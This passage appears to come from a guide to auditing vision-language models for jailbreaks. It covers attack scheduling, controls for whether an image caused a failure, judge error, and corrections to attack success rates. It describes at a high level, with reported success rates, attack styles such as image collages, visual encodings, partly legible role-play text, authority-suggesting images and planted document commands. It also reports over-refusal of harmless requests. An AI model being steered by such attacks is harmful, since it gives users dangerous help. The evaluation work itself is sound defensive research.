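*JailbreakSkill* (2026) applies a similar rule separately to each type of harm, with 16 reusable attacks and at most ten calls to the target per request, and found it useful for deciding which attacks to try first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) also counts the resources used by the scheduling itself, which matters if a language model makes each choice. These three papers deal with language models, but the reasoning also applies to VLMs. Image attacks can take more work per attempt,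 since a person or program has to make the picture.

A bandit algorithm is good at finding failures but less suitable for measuring how common they are. It chooses different attacks for different models, so the results are hard to compare. Auditors should therefore use part of the budget to apply a fixed set of attacks to every request, and the rest for adaptive search.

Auditors should choose the fixed set of attacks that together find the most failures. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 of 100 practice requests. Attack B succeeds on 35, but A already succeeded on 33 of them. Attack C succeeds on only 15, of which 12 are new. A and B together succeed on 42 requests, while A and C succeed on 52, so C is the better second choice despite its lower success rate. If the attacks differ in price, auditors can compare new failures per dollar. As with optimised images, they should keep the practice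 requests out of the final test.

In the invoice example, the dishonest customer gets ten conversations for each of 120 requests. The auditors could use five for fixed attacks of different kinds, including a surrogate image, a picture with readable content and a text-only attack. An automated attacker could use the other five, starting each with a new idea. It could also revise each idea over up to five turns, although earlier refusals would remain in the target's context. The auditors would have to choose attacks that fit within the $500 limit.

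Human testers could then work on the requests for which every earlier attack had failed. Their successes would show that jailbreaks exist for those requests, but auditors should list them separately because only some requests were tested by humans. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a bandit algorithm to choose among attack styles, suggests that auditors could also use this method to decide when to bring in human testers.

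The variety of failures matters as well as their number. Two models could both fail on 40% of requests, one because of a single weakness and the other because of four unrelated weaknesses that each cause a quarter of the failures. One good fix could bring the first model's rate close to zero. Fixing one weakness in the second model would still leave a rate of 30%, and attackers could switch to the other three. *Red-Bandit* proposes looking at which attack styles its algorithm ends up choosing, since they can reveal weaknesses specific to a model.

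Researchers usually measure variety by using another model to compare the attacks. On one such scale, ARMS scored 0.423 and X-Teaming 0.216. These scores can be too low. OpenRT gave JOOD a diversity score of almost zero, even though it was the most successful image attack on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues found that JOOD always uses the same text but varies its pictures considerably, so a measure based on text misses most of the variety. Scores can also be too high, because very different pictures can exploit the same weakness. Auditors should therefore group successful attacks by the weakness they seem to exploit and the kind of harm in the answer, and report the number of failures in each group.

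## Checking whether the image caused the failure

Once auditors have a list of successful attacks, they need to know what made each one work. Even when an attack includes an image, the model might have answered the same request without it, or the attack's wording alone might have gotten past the model's refusals. The model has failed either way, but the fix depends on the cause. Training on more images won't help much if the wording caused the failure.

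### Four controls

To find the cause, auditors run the same base requests under different conditions and compare the success rates. Four controls are especially useful:

- The plain request as text, with no image. This gives the failure rate without any attack.
- The plain request with an irrelevant image, such as a blank canvas or a landscape. This tests whether adding any image changes the answer.
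- The whole attack rewritten as text. If the attack hides the request in a puzzle made of pictures, the control hides it in a similar puzzle made of words.
- The same words moved into the image. The auditors keep the wording of a text attack but give the model a legible picture of it.

Suppose two image attacks both succeed 40% of the time, and the auditors run the first three controls on each.

| Condition | Attack A | Attack B |
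|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no image | 4% | 4% |
| Plain request, irrelevant image | 5% | 5% |
| Attack rewritten as text | 38% | 6% |
| Attack with its image | 40% | 40% |

Attack A works almost as well in text, so the disguise causes the failure, and the developer has to fix it for typed requests too. Attack B depends on the image. Without the third control, the two attacks would look the same.

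An image with optimised pixels has no text version, so the best control is the original picture with the same accompanying text. Every condition should also get the same number of attempts.

### Requests that never needed a picture

Early benchmarks often lacked these controls. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a safety classifier to check four public sets of harmful image-text pairs. In each set, more than 97% of the pairs that the classifier called unsafe were also unsafe from the text alone. A model could therefore do well on these sets while ignoring the images. Safety training on text alone raised LLaVA-1.5's safety score on SafeBench from 51% to 96%, close to the 99% from training on both images and text. Hu and colleagues then built 2,241 pairs in which the text looks harmless without the image. Text-only training did worse on these pairs than training with images.

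More recent attacks pass the first two controls. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models in three ways: as plain text, with an unrelated photograph, and through an attack that puts the request into a collage.

| Model | Text only | Unrelated photograph | Attack collage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% | 28.4% |
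| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 60% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 84% |

The models rarely answered the plain requests, and adding an ordinary photograph made little difference. But the attack also replaced the typed request with innocent-looking text, and the researchers didn't test a text-only version of the attack. The last column therefore measures the effect of the whole attack, not just the image.

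It is even harder to tell which part of an image matters. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, enlarging the collage from one picture to twelve seemed to raise the success rate on Gemma 3 4B by 46 percentage points. They later realised that the smaller collages had left out the written request. When they kept the request and varied only the number of different pictures around it, the success rate stayed at about 46%. A difference in padding and borders, which they hadn't set out to study, came with a 19-point gap in success rate on the same model.

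Only one comparison met the researchers' standard for crediting an effect to a single measured property. On Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the background scenes so that they no longer matched the requests lowered attack success by 12 points. The researchers found no clear effect of this kind on the other four models. Claude's results were hard to interpret because the provider's interface blocked 41.5% of the requests with matching scenes but only 1% of those with mismatched ones. Auditors who compare images on a hosted product should check whether a filter stopped the request before the model answered.

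### A blank image can change refusals

An irrelevant image can change how readily a model refuses, so it is not always a neutral control. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and to 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. The blank image clearly made the model stricter in ten settings and looser in seven.

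They used harmless requests as well as harmful ones to separate a general change in strictness from a change in how well the model tells the two apart. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, its strictness is

½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals rose from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones. Its strictness therefore rose from ½ (1.29 − 0.25) = 0.52 to ½ (1.85 + 0.65) = 1.25. An audit that used only harmful requests would have seen a small improvement and missed the large rise in needless refusals. In the opposite direction, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests without the blank image and 29.3% with it.

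Ordinary photographs usually had about the same effect as the blank image. Adding filler text of the same length as the image had a much smaller effect, or the opposite one, in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers tried it. So the extra length doesn't explain most of the change.

Li and colleagues searched ten VLMs for refusal neurons and concluded that refusals depend mainly on the text, which Zhang and colleagues dispute. The choice of requests may explain part of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues used requests that models reliably refuse as text, which leaves little room for an image to make a model stricter. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because MiMo-VL-7B refused 93.9% of Zhang and colleagues' harmful requests as text but only 69.6% with the blank image.

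The changes in strictness ranged from −0.95 to +0.76 across the 22 settings, but their mean was almost exactly zero, so an average can hide the effect. Auditors should therefore run this control on the model they are auditing and compare the attack image with both a plain image and no image.

### MMJailBench

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, built a benchmark around comparisons of this kind. It combines

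272 harmful requests × 6 framings × 5 visual contexts × 2 carriers = 16,320 cases

The framing is the wording around a request, such as a story, an academic analysis or computer code. The visual context is a picture of a danger, a work scene, a professional role, an identity credential or an authorisation document. The carrier is the form of the instruction, either typed text or legible words in the image. The benchmark includes every combination, so the researchers could vary one factor while keeping the others the same.

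Running every case on 16 models produced 261,120 answers. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and a score of at least 4 counted as a successful attack. The average attack success rate ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5, which judged its own answers, to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V.

The next table covers six of the 16 models. The last three columns give the percentage-point difference between the most and least successful versions of each factor.

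| Model | Average ASR | Framing | Visual context | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 59.7 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6% | 35.3 | 4.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5% | 90.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% | 62.6 | 11.3 | 1.5 |

Of these three factors, wording mattered most on 15 of the 16 models. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same requests succeeded 91% of the time under one framing and less than 1% under another. On 14 models, success varied even more between individual requests, but a range across 272 requests tends to be wider than one across six framings.

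In a separate test of the images, the average success rate was 34.77% with no image. Adding an authorisation document raised it by 12.96 percentage points, and adding an identity credential raised it by 10.47. The other three contexts added between 8 and 11 points, while blank, noisy and nature images added at most 2.19. Pictures that suggest authority therefore seem to weaken refusals, though not on every model. Authorisation documents were the most successful of the five contexts on eight models and the least successful on two. The researchers didn't test the same authorisation as typed text, so the claim of authority may matter more than the picture.

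Moving the instruction into the image lowered average attack success from 50.70% to 40.59%. The difference ranged from less than one point on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 50 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. However, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) reported in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* that turning harmful requests into pictures of text raised success by an average of 6.99 points across three open models. Neither average reliably predicts the effect on a new model.

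### An attack that worked better as an image

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) compared four image attacks with text versions of the same ideas. One of the attacks encodes a request visually, so the model has to decode it before answering. With five attempts per request, this attack succeeded on 40.9% of 159 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, while its text version succeeded on 10.7%. With one attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%.

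Another attack, which presents parts of the request as riddles, had the opposite result. The table gives success rates for both attacks, with the same limits on attempts for the image and text versions.

| Model | Encoding, image | Encoding, text | Riddles, image | Riddles, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 89.3% | 52.2% | 67.9% |
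| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% | 84.9% | 38.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% | 86.8% | 29.6% | 51.6% |

The full study has results for both the image and text versions of an attack in 23 pairings of a model and an attack. The image version did better in 11 and the text version in 12, so images had no general advantage in this study. The result for the encoding on Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most striking exception.

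This result is compatible with MMJailBench because the two studies changed different things. In MMJailBench, the picture contains the instruction in readable words, and a model that reads them may refuse as it would if someone had typed them. With the visual encoding, the model must first work out the request from the pictures, and its refusal training may not cover requests in that form. MMJailBench's figures for the two carriers are also averages over 16 models, while the 40.9% comes from one attack on one model.

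### Refusing or misreading

An attack can also fail because the model misread the image, which isn't evidence of safety. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a conditional success rate, which leaves out the misread cases:

conditional success rate = successes / (all cases − misread cases)

Suppose a model misreads 200 of 1,000 cases, and the attack succeeds in 80 of the 800 it reads correctly. The overall success rate is 80 / 1,000 = 8%. The success rate conditional on a correct reading is 80 / 800 = 10%.

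The overall rate estimates how often an attacker would succeed against the current model, so it is the more direct evidence for deciding whether to release that version. The conditional rate estimates how often the model gives harmful help once it has understood the request, which makes it more useful for comparing models that read images with different accuracy, or for judging what might happen after an upgrade.

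In MMJailBench, models misunderstood 0.37% of the typed instructions and 4.14% of those in images. Excluding these cases, attacks succeeded 50.89% of the time with typed instructions and 42.34% with instructions in images. The gap shrinks from 10.1 points to 8.6, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of it.

Misreading mattered much more for the visual encoding on Claude Haiku 4.5. The next table gives the outcomes over all five attempts.

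| Outcome | Image version | Text version |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 45.8% | 95.2% |
| Misunderstood | 37.2% | 0.6% |
| Gave partial help | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Gave full help | 13.5% | 3.9% |

If only full help counts, the conditional rate is 13.5 / 62.8 = 21.5% for the image version and still 3.9% for the text version. The overall rates therefore understate how much the image weakened refusals when the model understood the request. However, those cases may not be typical, since the requests that are easiest to decode could also be the ones the model is most willing to answer.

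The conditional rate also depends on whether the judge can recognise a misreading. Azulay and colleagues used three judge models, and about three quarters of the disagreements between them were over whether an answer was a misunderstanding. MMJailBench counts an answer that only copies out the text in the picture as a misunderstanding, although the model has clearly read the words. A vague refusal has the opposite problem, because the model may not have read the picture.

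It is safer to test separately whether a model can read the image. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in documents and gave the documents to models as text or as page images. In a separate conversation, they asked three of the models to copy out the planted passage without obeying it. For one kind of command in page images, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied out 91% correctly but obeyed only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied out 52% correctly and obeyed none.

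Qwen3-VL-8B also received uncorrected machine-made transcripts of the pages. It obeyed 42% of the commands in the transcripts, but only 1% of those in the page images. Poor legibility therefore can't explain most of the failures. The test used planted commands, not harmful requests, so the percentages don't apply to jailbreaks. Auditors can still use the same method.

A failed transcription doesn't always mean that the model couldn't read the words. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy out another kind of command from the text documents, it obeyed the command instead in 89 of 90 cases.

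### When better vision makes an attack work

Azulay and colleagues warn that many of their attacks may have failed because of the models' limited visual reasoning, and that the same attacks could become more effective as models improve. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose an upgrade lets the model read the 200 cases it used to misread and changes nothing else. If the model refuses all 200, the overall rate stays at 8%. If it gives harmful help at the same rate as in the other 800, the overall rate rises to 10%. In the worst case, it gives harmful help with all 200, and the overall rate rises to (80 + 200) / 1,000 = 28%. The conditional rate of 10% therefore predicts the upgraded model's overall rate only if the model gives harmful help equally often in both groups.

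Making the text in an image easier to read can also raise attack success at first and then lower it. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) turned 770 harmful queries into role-play prompts and rendered them as images at many levels of legibility. The attacks almost never worked when the text was unreadable. Success rose sharply as the text became partly legible, then fell back to near the level for typed text once it was clear.

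On Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the typed prompts succeeded, but 42.9% of the pictures did at the legibility level where attacks worked most often. The model read 92% of the characters correctly at that level. On Qwen3-VL-32B, 36.7% of typed prompts and 86.2% of pictures succeeded. Song and colleagues chose the level separately for each model, so the picture rates apply to the conditions where each model was most vulnerable, not to typical images.

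They suggest that deciphering the text interferes with the model's safety judgement. Inside one of the models, signs that the content was harmful appeared in later layers when the text was partly legible than when it was clear. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

An upgrade could therefore make an unreadable image partly legible and expose a failure, while a further improvement could bring the refusal back. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) also suggests that being good at reading text in images helps models resist attacks that use pictures of text. However, it compares different models, which may also differ in their safety training.

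Auditors should keep the cases that a model misread and run them again whenever the developer changes the vision encoder or the way the product resizes images. Before release, they can also give the model clearer versions of those images. If the clearer versions produce harmful answers, the attack's original success rate was low partly because the model misread the images.

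## Deciding which answers count as successful attacks

A success rate depends on the judge as well as on the attack and the model. Switching judges can change the rate by 30 percentage points for the same answers. Auditors therefore need a judge that fits the success criterion in their scope, and an estimate of how often that judge is wrong.

### Why a missing refusal isn't enough

When Azulay and colleagues attacked Claude Haiku 4.5 with the visual encoding, the model refused less than half the time, but most of its other answers were misunderstandings. They counted only full compliance, meaning clear and usable help, as a success.

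An answer can also be detailed, on topic and wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) set models up to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them. Every attack got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Auditors rarely have an answer key for harmful requests, so a judge can easily mistake a confident but wrong answer for real help. Graders using the guide in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) should look for subtle factual errors and give no credit for general information or ethical alternatives.

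Evaluators can miss successful attacks if they stop reading at a refusal. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran text attacks on three Claude models and read a sample of the confirmed successes. Roughly a fifth of the sampled responses opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied what the attacker wanted. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

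Careful human labellers can apply different definitions of a successful attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges for text attacks, malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful because the labels measured whether the model tried to comply. The same code would count as a failed attack under the invoice assistant's scope, which requires specific, usable help. Auditors may want to record both whether the model tried to comply, which helps them assess refusal training, and whether its answer was usable, which helps them assess harm.

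### Kinds of judge

Phrase matching is the simplest method. A program looks for a stock refusal at the start of the answer and records a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it leads to both of the mistakes described above.

A classifier can be trained on labelled examples to judge whether an attack succeeded. HarmBench's classifier is a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned to decide whether an answer is an instance of a described harmful behaviour. General toxicity classifiers are less suitable, partly because a harmful answer can use neutral language, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*.

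Many studies ask a general language model for a single verdict on whether an attack succeeded. JailbreakBench does this with a fixed set of instructions. JailbreakRadar requires the answer to add something beyond the prompt, stay relevant, and give some of the requested information or at least show willingness to give it, so an incomplete answer can count as a success.

A rubric makes the language model score separate qualities of each answer. StrongReject gives refusals a zero, rates other answers for how specific and how convincing they are, and combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. A convincing answer can still be false, so a rubric doesn't remove the need for expertise.

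JADES breaks the request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences relevant to each one and scores them. Suppose the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, and an answer scores 0, 0.25 and 1. The total is

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.275

JADES uses a threshold of 0.25, so this answer counts as a success even though it contains nothing useful about the most important sub-question. Auditors who require a complete answer would need a higher threshold. JailMeter, a related method, extracts the relevant parts of an answer and judges only those.

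In a human panel, several people label each answer and usually settle disagreements by majority vote. Panels are slow and expensive, and their members need specialist knowledge to spot technical errors. Members also disagree, so their labels can serve as a reference but may be wrong.

Every kind of judge should see the base request. In many image attacks, the typed text looks innocent, and a judge who saw only that text and the answer might not realise what the attacker wanted.

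### Six judges on the same answers

In September 2026, Mu compared six judges (HarmBench, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar, StrongReject, JADES and JailMeter) on two sets of human-labelled answers. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four older models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with no refusals, and its labellers counted 73 as successes. HarmBench used its own classifier, while the other five judges ran on the same language model, so differences between those five came from their methods.

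The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes, with recall, the share of real successes that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Judge | Answers | Accuracy | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | JailbreakQR | 92.3% | 92.5% | 5.8% |
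| StrongReject | JailbreakQR | 89.5% | 89.8% | ≈ 8% |
| HarmBench | JailbreakQR | 88.3% | 88.5% | ≈ 9% |
| JADES | JailMeter-Eva | 95.2% | 89.3% | 3.9% |
| StrongReject | JailMeter-Eva | 93.0% | 85.0% | ≈ 6% |
| JailbreakBench | JailMeter-Eva | 85.5% | 69.6% | ≈ 12% |

The rates marked ≈ are calculated from the accuracy, the F1 score and the number of real successes. JailbreakBench also had the lowest F1 on JailbreakQR, at 81.2%. JailbreakRadar and JailMeter matched the human labels less closely than the top three judges did.

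Accuracy alone is misleading when successful attacks are rare. A judge that called every answer in JailMeter-Eva a failure would be right 78% of the time, so JailbreakBench's 85.5% accuracy is only about 7.5 percentage points better.

JADES introduced JailbreakQR and JailMeter introduced JailMeter-Eva, so each set may reflect its creators' idea of success. JADES ranked first on both, which suggests that its lead didn't come only from being tested on its own set. But both sets contain only English text attacks, so the judges never had to decide whether a model had misread a picture, which was the hardest distinction for Azulay and colleagues' judges.

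*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much lower accuracy for automated judges. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with it on only 1,437. On a balanced sample, four other judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only flagged answers, which removed most of the plain refusals, and those are easy to classify. Some of its attacks also tried up to 10,000 prompts per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. It therefore tested judges on the answers that are hardest to classify, which automated attackers tend to produce, while Mu's study tested them on a more ordinary mix.

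### When judges disagree

Azulay and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a panel of judges. The panel was unanimous in 84.3% of 3,975 runs. Of the 624 disagreements, 35.4% were between misunderstanding and full compliance, and only 3.8% were between refusal and full compliance. When there was no majority, the researchers took the lowest score, which makes their success rates conservative. However, two of the judges were also models under attack, and language models can be biased towards their own answers.

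Other studies found much larger differences. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, tested five models with text attacks spread over several turns. They scored the attacks with two recent safety classifiers, and the success rates were as follows:

| Model | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 48.8% |
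| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.0% | 59.3% |

The judges differed by about 30 percentage points on two of the models. Qwen3-8B was the least safe of the five according to Qwen3Guard and the safest according to gpt-oss-safeguard, so the choice of judge could determine which model passes an audit.

Even with a larger panel of judges, someone has to choose how many votes make an attack successful. Franco's study used five language models to recheck 6,840 answers that an earlier judge had flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20.0% harmful. The next table shows how the success rates on the Claude models changed with the number of votes required.

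| Model | One vote | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.9% | 8.2% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 was the safest under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depended on the rule. The panel reviewed only the answers that the earlier judge had counted as successes, so it could remove false successes but could not find successful attacks the judge had missed.

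Judges can agree closely when they share a rubric, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), a study of attacks on VLMs, two judges scored the same GPT-4o answers with identical instructions and got success rates of 82.02% and 81.13%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

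### How judge errors change the success rate

As before, α is the true success rate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, which is the same as recall. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it miscounts. Real successes make up α of the answers and failures make up 1 − α, so the judge will on average report

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

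Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally unsafe systems can get different scores. Both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. The error rates that produce these figures are:

| | TPR | FPR | Successes counted per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 38 real + 8 false = 46 |
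| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 45 real + 15 false = 60 |

The judge misses more of A's real successes and miscounts more of B's failures. Reporting its overall accuracy would hide the problem completely.

Song and colleagues found such a difference when they checked Llama Guard, another safety classifier, against human labels. Its false-positive rate was 60.0% on the DeepSeek model and 2.4% on Llama 3.1 8B. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which two judges often mistook for harm. They also suggest that attacks using gibberish may produce more incoherent answers and so more false successes. The same could be true of optimised images that look like static.

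A judge's false-positive rate can also change when a model declines differently. Suppose a judge never counts a plain refusal as a successful attack but counts 12% of other failed attacks as successful. Its false-positive rate is 6% if half of the failed attacks end in plain refusals, and 10.8% if only a tenth do. In the human red-teaming study described earlier, GPT-5 gave far fewer stock refusals than GPT-4o, so error rates measured on GPT-4o might not have applied to GPT-5.

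### Correcting the success rate

Auditors who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. On JailbreakQR, JADES had an FPR of 0.058, and its accuracy and F1 imply a TPR of about 0.90. With those values, a measured rate of 12% becomes

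(0.12 − 0.058) / (0.90 − 0.058) = 0.062 / 0.842 ≈ 7.4%

| Measured ASR | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% |
| 12% | 7.4% |
| 37% | 37% |
| 80% | 88% |

Even if no attack succeeded, the judge would report a success rate of 5.8% on average, so a measured rate of 6% is almost entirely judge error. When the measured rate is above about 37%, the judge misses more real successes than it wrongly counts, so correcting for its errors raises the rate.

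This matters most when comparing fairly safe models. If one model scores 12% and another 6%, the first seems twice as easy to jailbreak. The correction removes nearly all of the second model's apparent failures, although an estimate that close to zero is very uncertain.

### When the correction is unreliable

The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so it works only with a judge that is clearly better than guessing. An error of one percentage point in the measured rate changes the estimate by 1.2 points when the difference is 0.84, and by 10 points when it is 0.1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a judge of biology answers for which the difference was 0.09 for one model, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.38 for another.

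Small errors in the estimated false-positive rate also matter when successes are rare. JADES's 5.8% comes from roughly 190 failed attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Across that range, a measured success rate of 12% would be corrected to between about 10% and 2%. If the measured success rate is lower than the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. Auditors shouldn't round this up to zero and report that the model is safe, because the error rates may be wrong for that model.

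Using one model's error rates to correct another's results can make a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two equally unsafe systems, suppose auditors measure the judge's errors on system A and use them for both. A's estimate is correct at 50%, but B's becomes (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 73%, and the false gap between them grows from 14 points to 23. Fiedler found a real case, also from exam questions, in which shared error rates reversed the ranking of two models with apparently high confidence. Auditors should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

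The correction also applies to individual answers, not to requests with several attempts. If a request counts as broken when any of ten answers is flagged, a judge with a false positive rate of 5.8% will wrongly flag at least one of ten harmless answers about 45% of the time (1 − 0.942¹⁰), assuming independent errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an example in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction, because it produced so many answers for the judge to get wrong. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers per request, instead of stopping at the first, so that people can check whether any is a real success.

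With a weak judge, it is often better to start from the human labels. A method called PPI++ takes the success rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it using the judge's results on the rest:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people find that 8% of attacks in the sample succeeded, while the judge marks 13% of the sample and 12% of the other answers as successes. With λ = 1, the estimate is 8 + 1 × (12 − 13) = 7%. In practice, λ is smaller when the judge is less informative. In Fiedler's simulations, this method stayed much more stable as judge quality fell, but it needs human labels for every model.

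### Checking the judge by hand

For *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), eight trained annotators labelled 2,869 answers, covering every combination of model, attack type and harm category in the study, so it was possible to look for errors in particular groups. In their study of image collages, Chen and colleagues had one person label only 250 answers but took extra samples near the judge's threshold, where one changed verdict matters most. The person agreed with the judge on 80% of the answers. Using the human labels instead would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points, depending on the condition, but would not have changed the study's main conclusions.

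Auditors can combine these approaches:

1. Write a labelling guide based on the success criterion, with rulings on partial help, wrong answers and refusals that go on to help. Test the labellers on examples with known labels before they start.
2. Group the answers by model and attack. From each group, sample answers that the judge flagged and answers that it rejected, with extra ones near the threshold.
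3. Give labellers the base request and the whole answer, but hide the judge's verdict and the names of the model and the attack. Have two people label each answer independently, and ask a specialist to settle disputes and check technical claims.
4. Weight the results to match the full set of answers, then calculate the TPR and FPR for each group.
5. Correct each group's success rate with its own error rates. If a group's TPR and FPR are close together, replace the judge or rely on human labels.
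6. Repeat the check after any change to the judge's model, instructions or threshold.

The weighting matters because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of flagged answers than the full set does. Suppose one attack on one model produces 1,000 answers, and the judge flags 120. People read 60 of the flagged answers and confirm that 36 are real successes. They also read 88 of the 880 answers the judge did not flag and find one real success.

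| | All answers | Read by people | Real successes found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 60 | 36 | 72 |
| Rejected | 880 | 88 | 1 | 10 |

The estimated true rate is 82 / 1,000 = 8.2%, compared with the judge's 12%. The judge's TPR is 72 / 82 = 88%, and its FPR is 48 / 918 = 5.2%. Without weighting, the auditors would have estimated a rate of 37 / 148 = 25%. The one success found among the rejected answers is weighted as ten, which makes this part of the estimate uncertain, so the auditors should read more rejected answers if the release decision depends on it.

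In the invoice example, the dishonest-customer test produces 1,200 conversations. If the judge flags 100 of them, people can read all 100, remove the false successes they recognise, and spend the remaining time reading a sample of the other 1,100.

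## Counting attempts and reporting uncertainty

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also reported. An attacker who fails can usually try again, and a model may answer the same input differently, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the tenth try.

### From one attempt to many

The one-shot rate counts success on a single attempt at each request. The best-of-K rate counts a request as broken if any of K attempts succeeds. Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and

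Pr(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The formula applies only if repeated attempts can turn out differently. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, so repeating the same input adds almost no information.

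In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 attempts in their own tests of text attacks were really one attempt repeated, because they had sent the same prompt each time at temperature zero. Reading the answers didn't reveal the problem, because each was a genuine answer from the model. They recommend dividing the number of different answers to each request by the number of attempts. A low result may mean that attempts were duplicated, although a filter that always returns the same refusal will also produce one.

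### What an average hides

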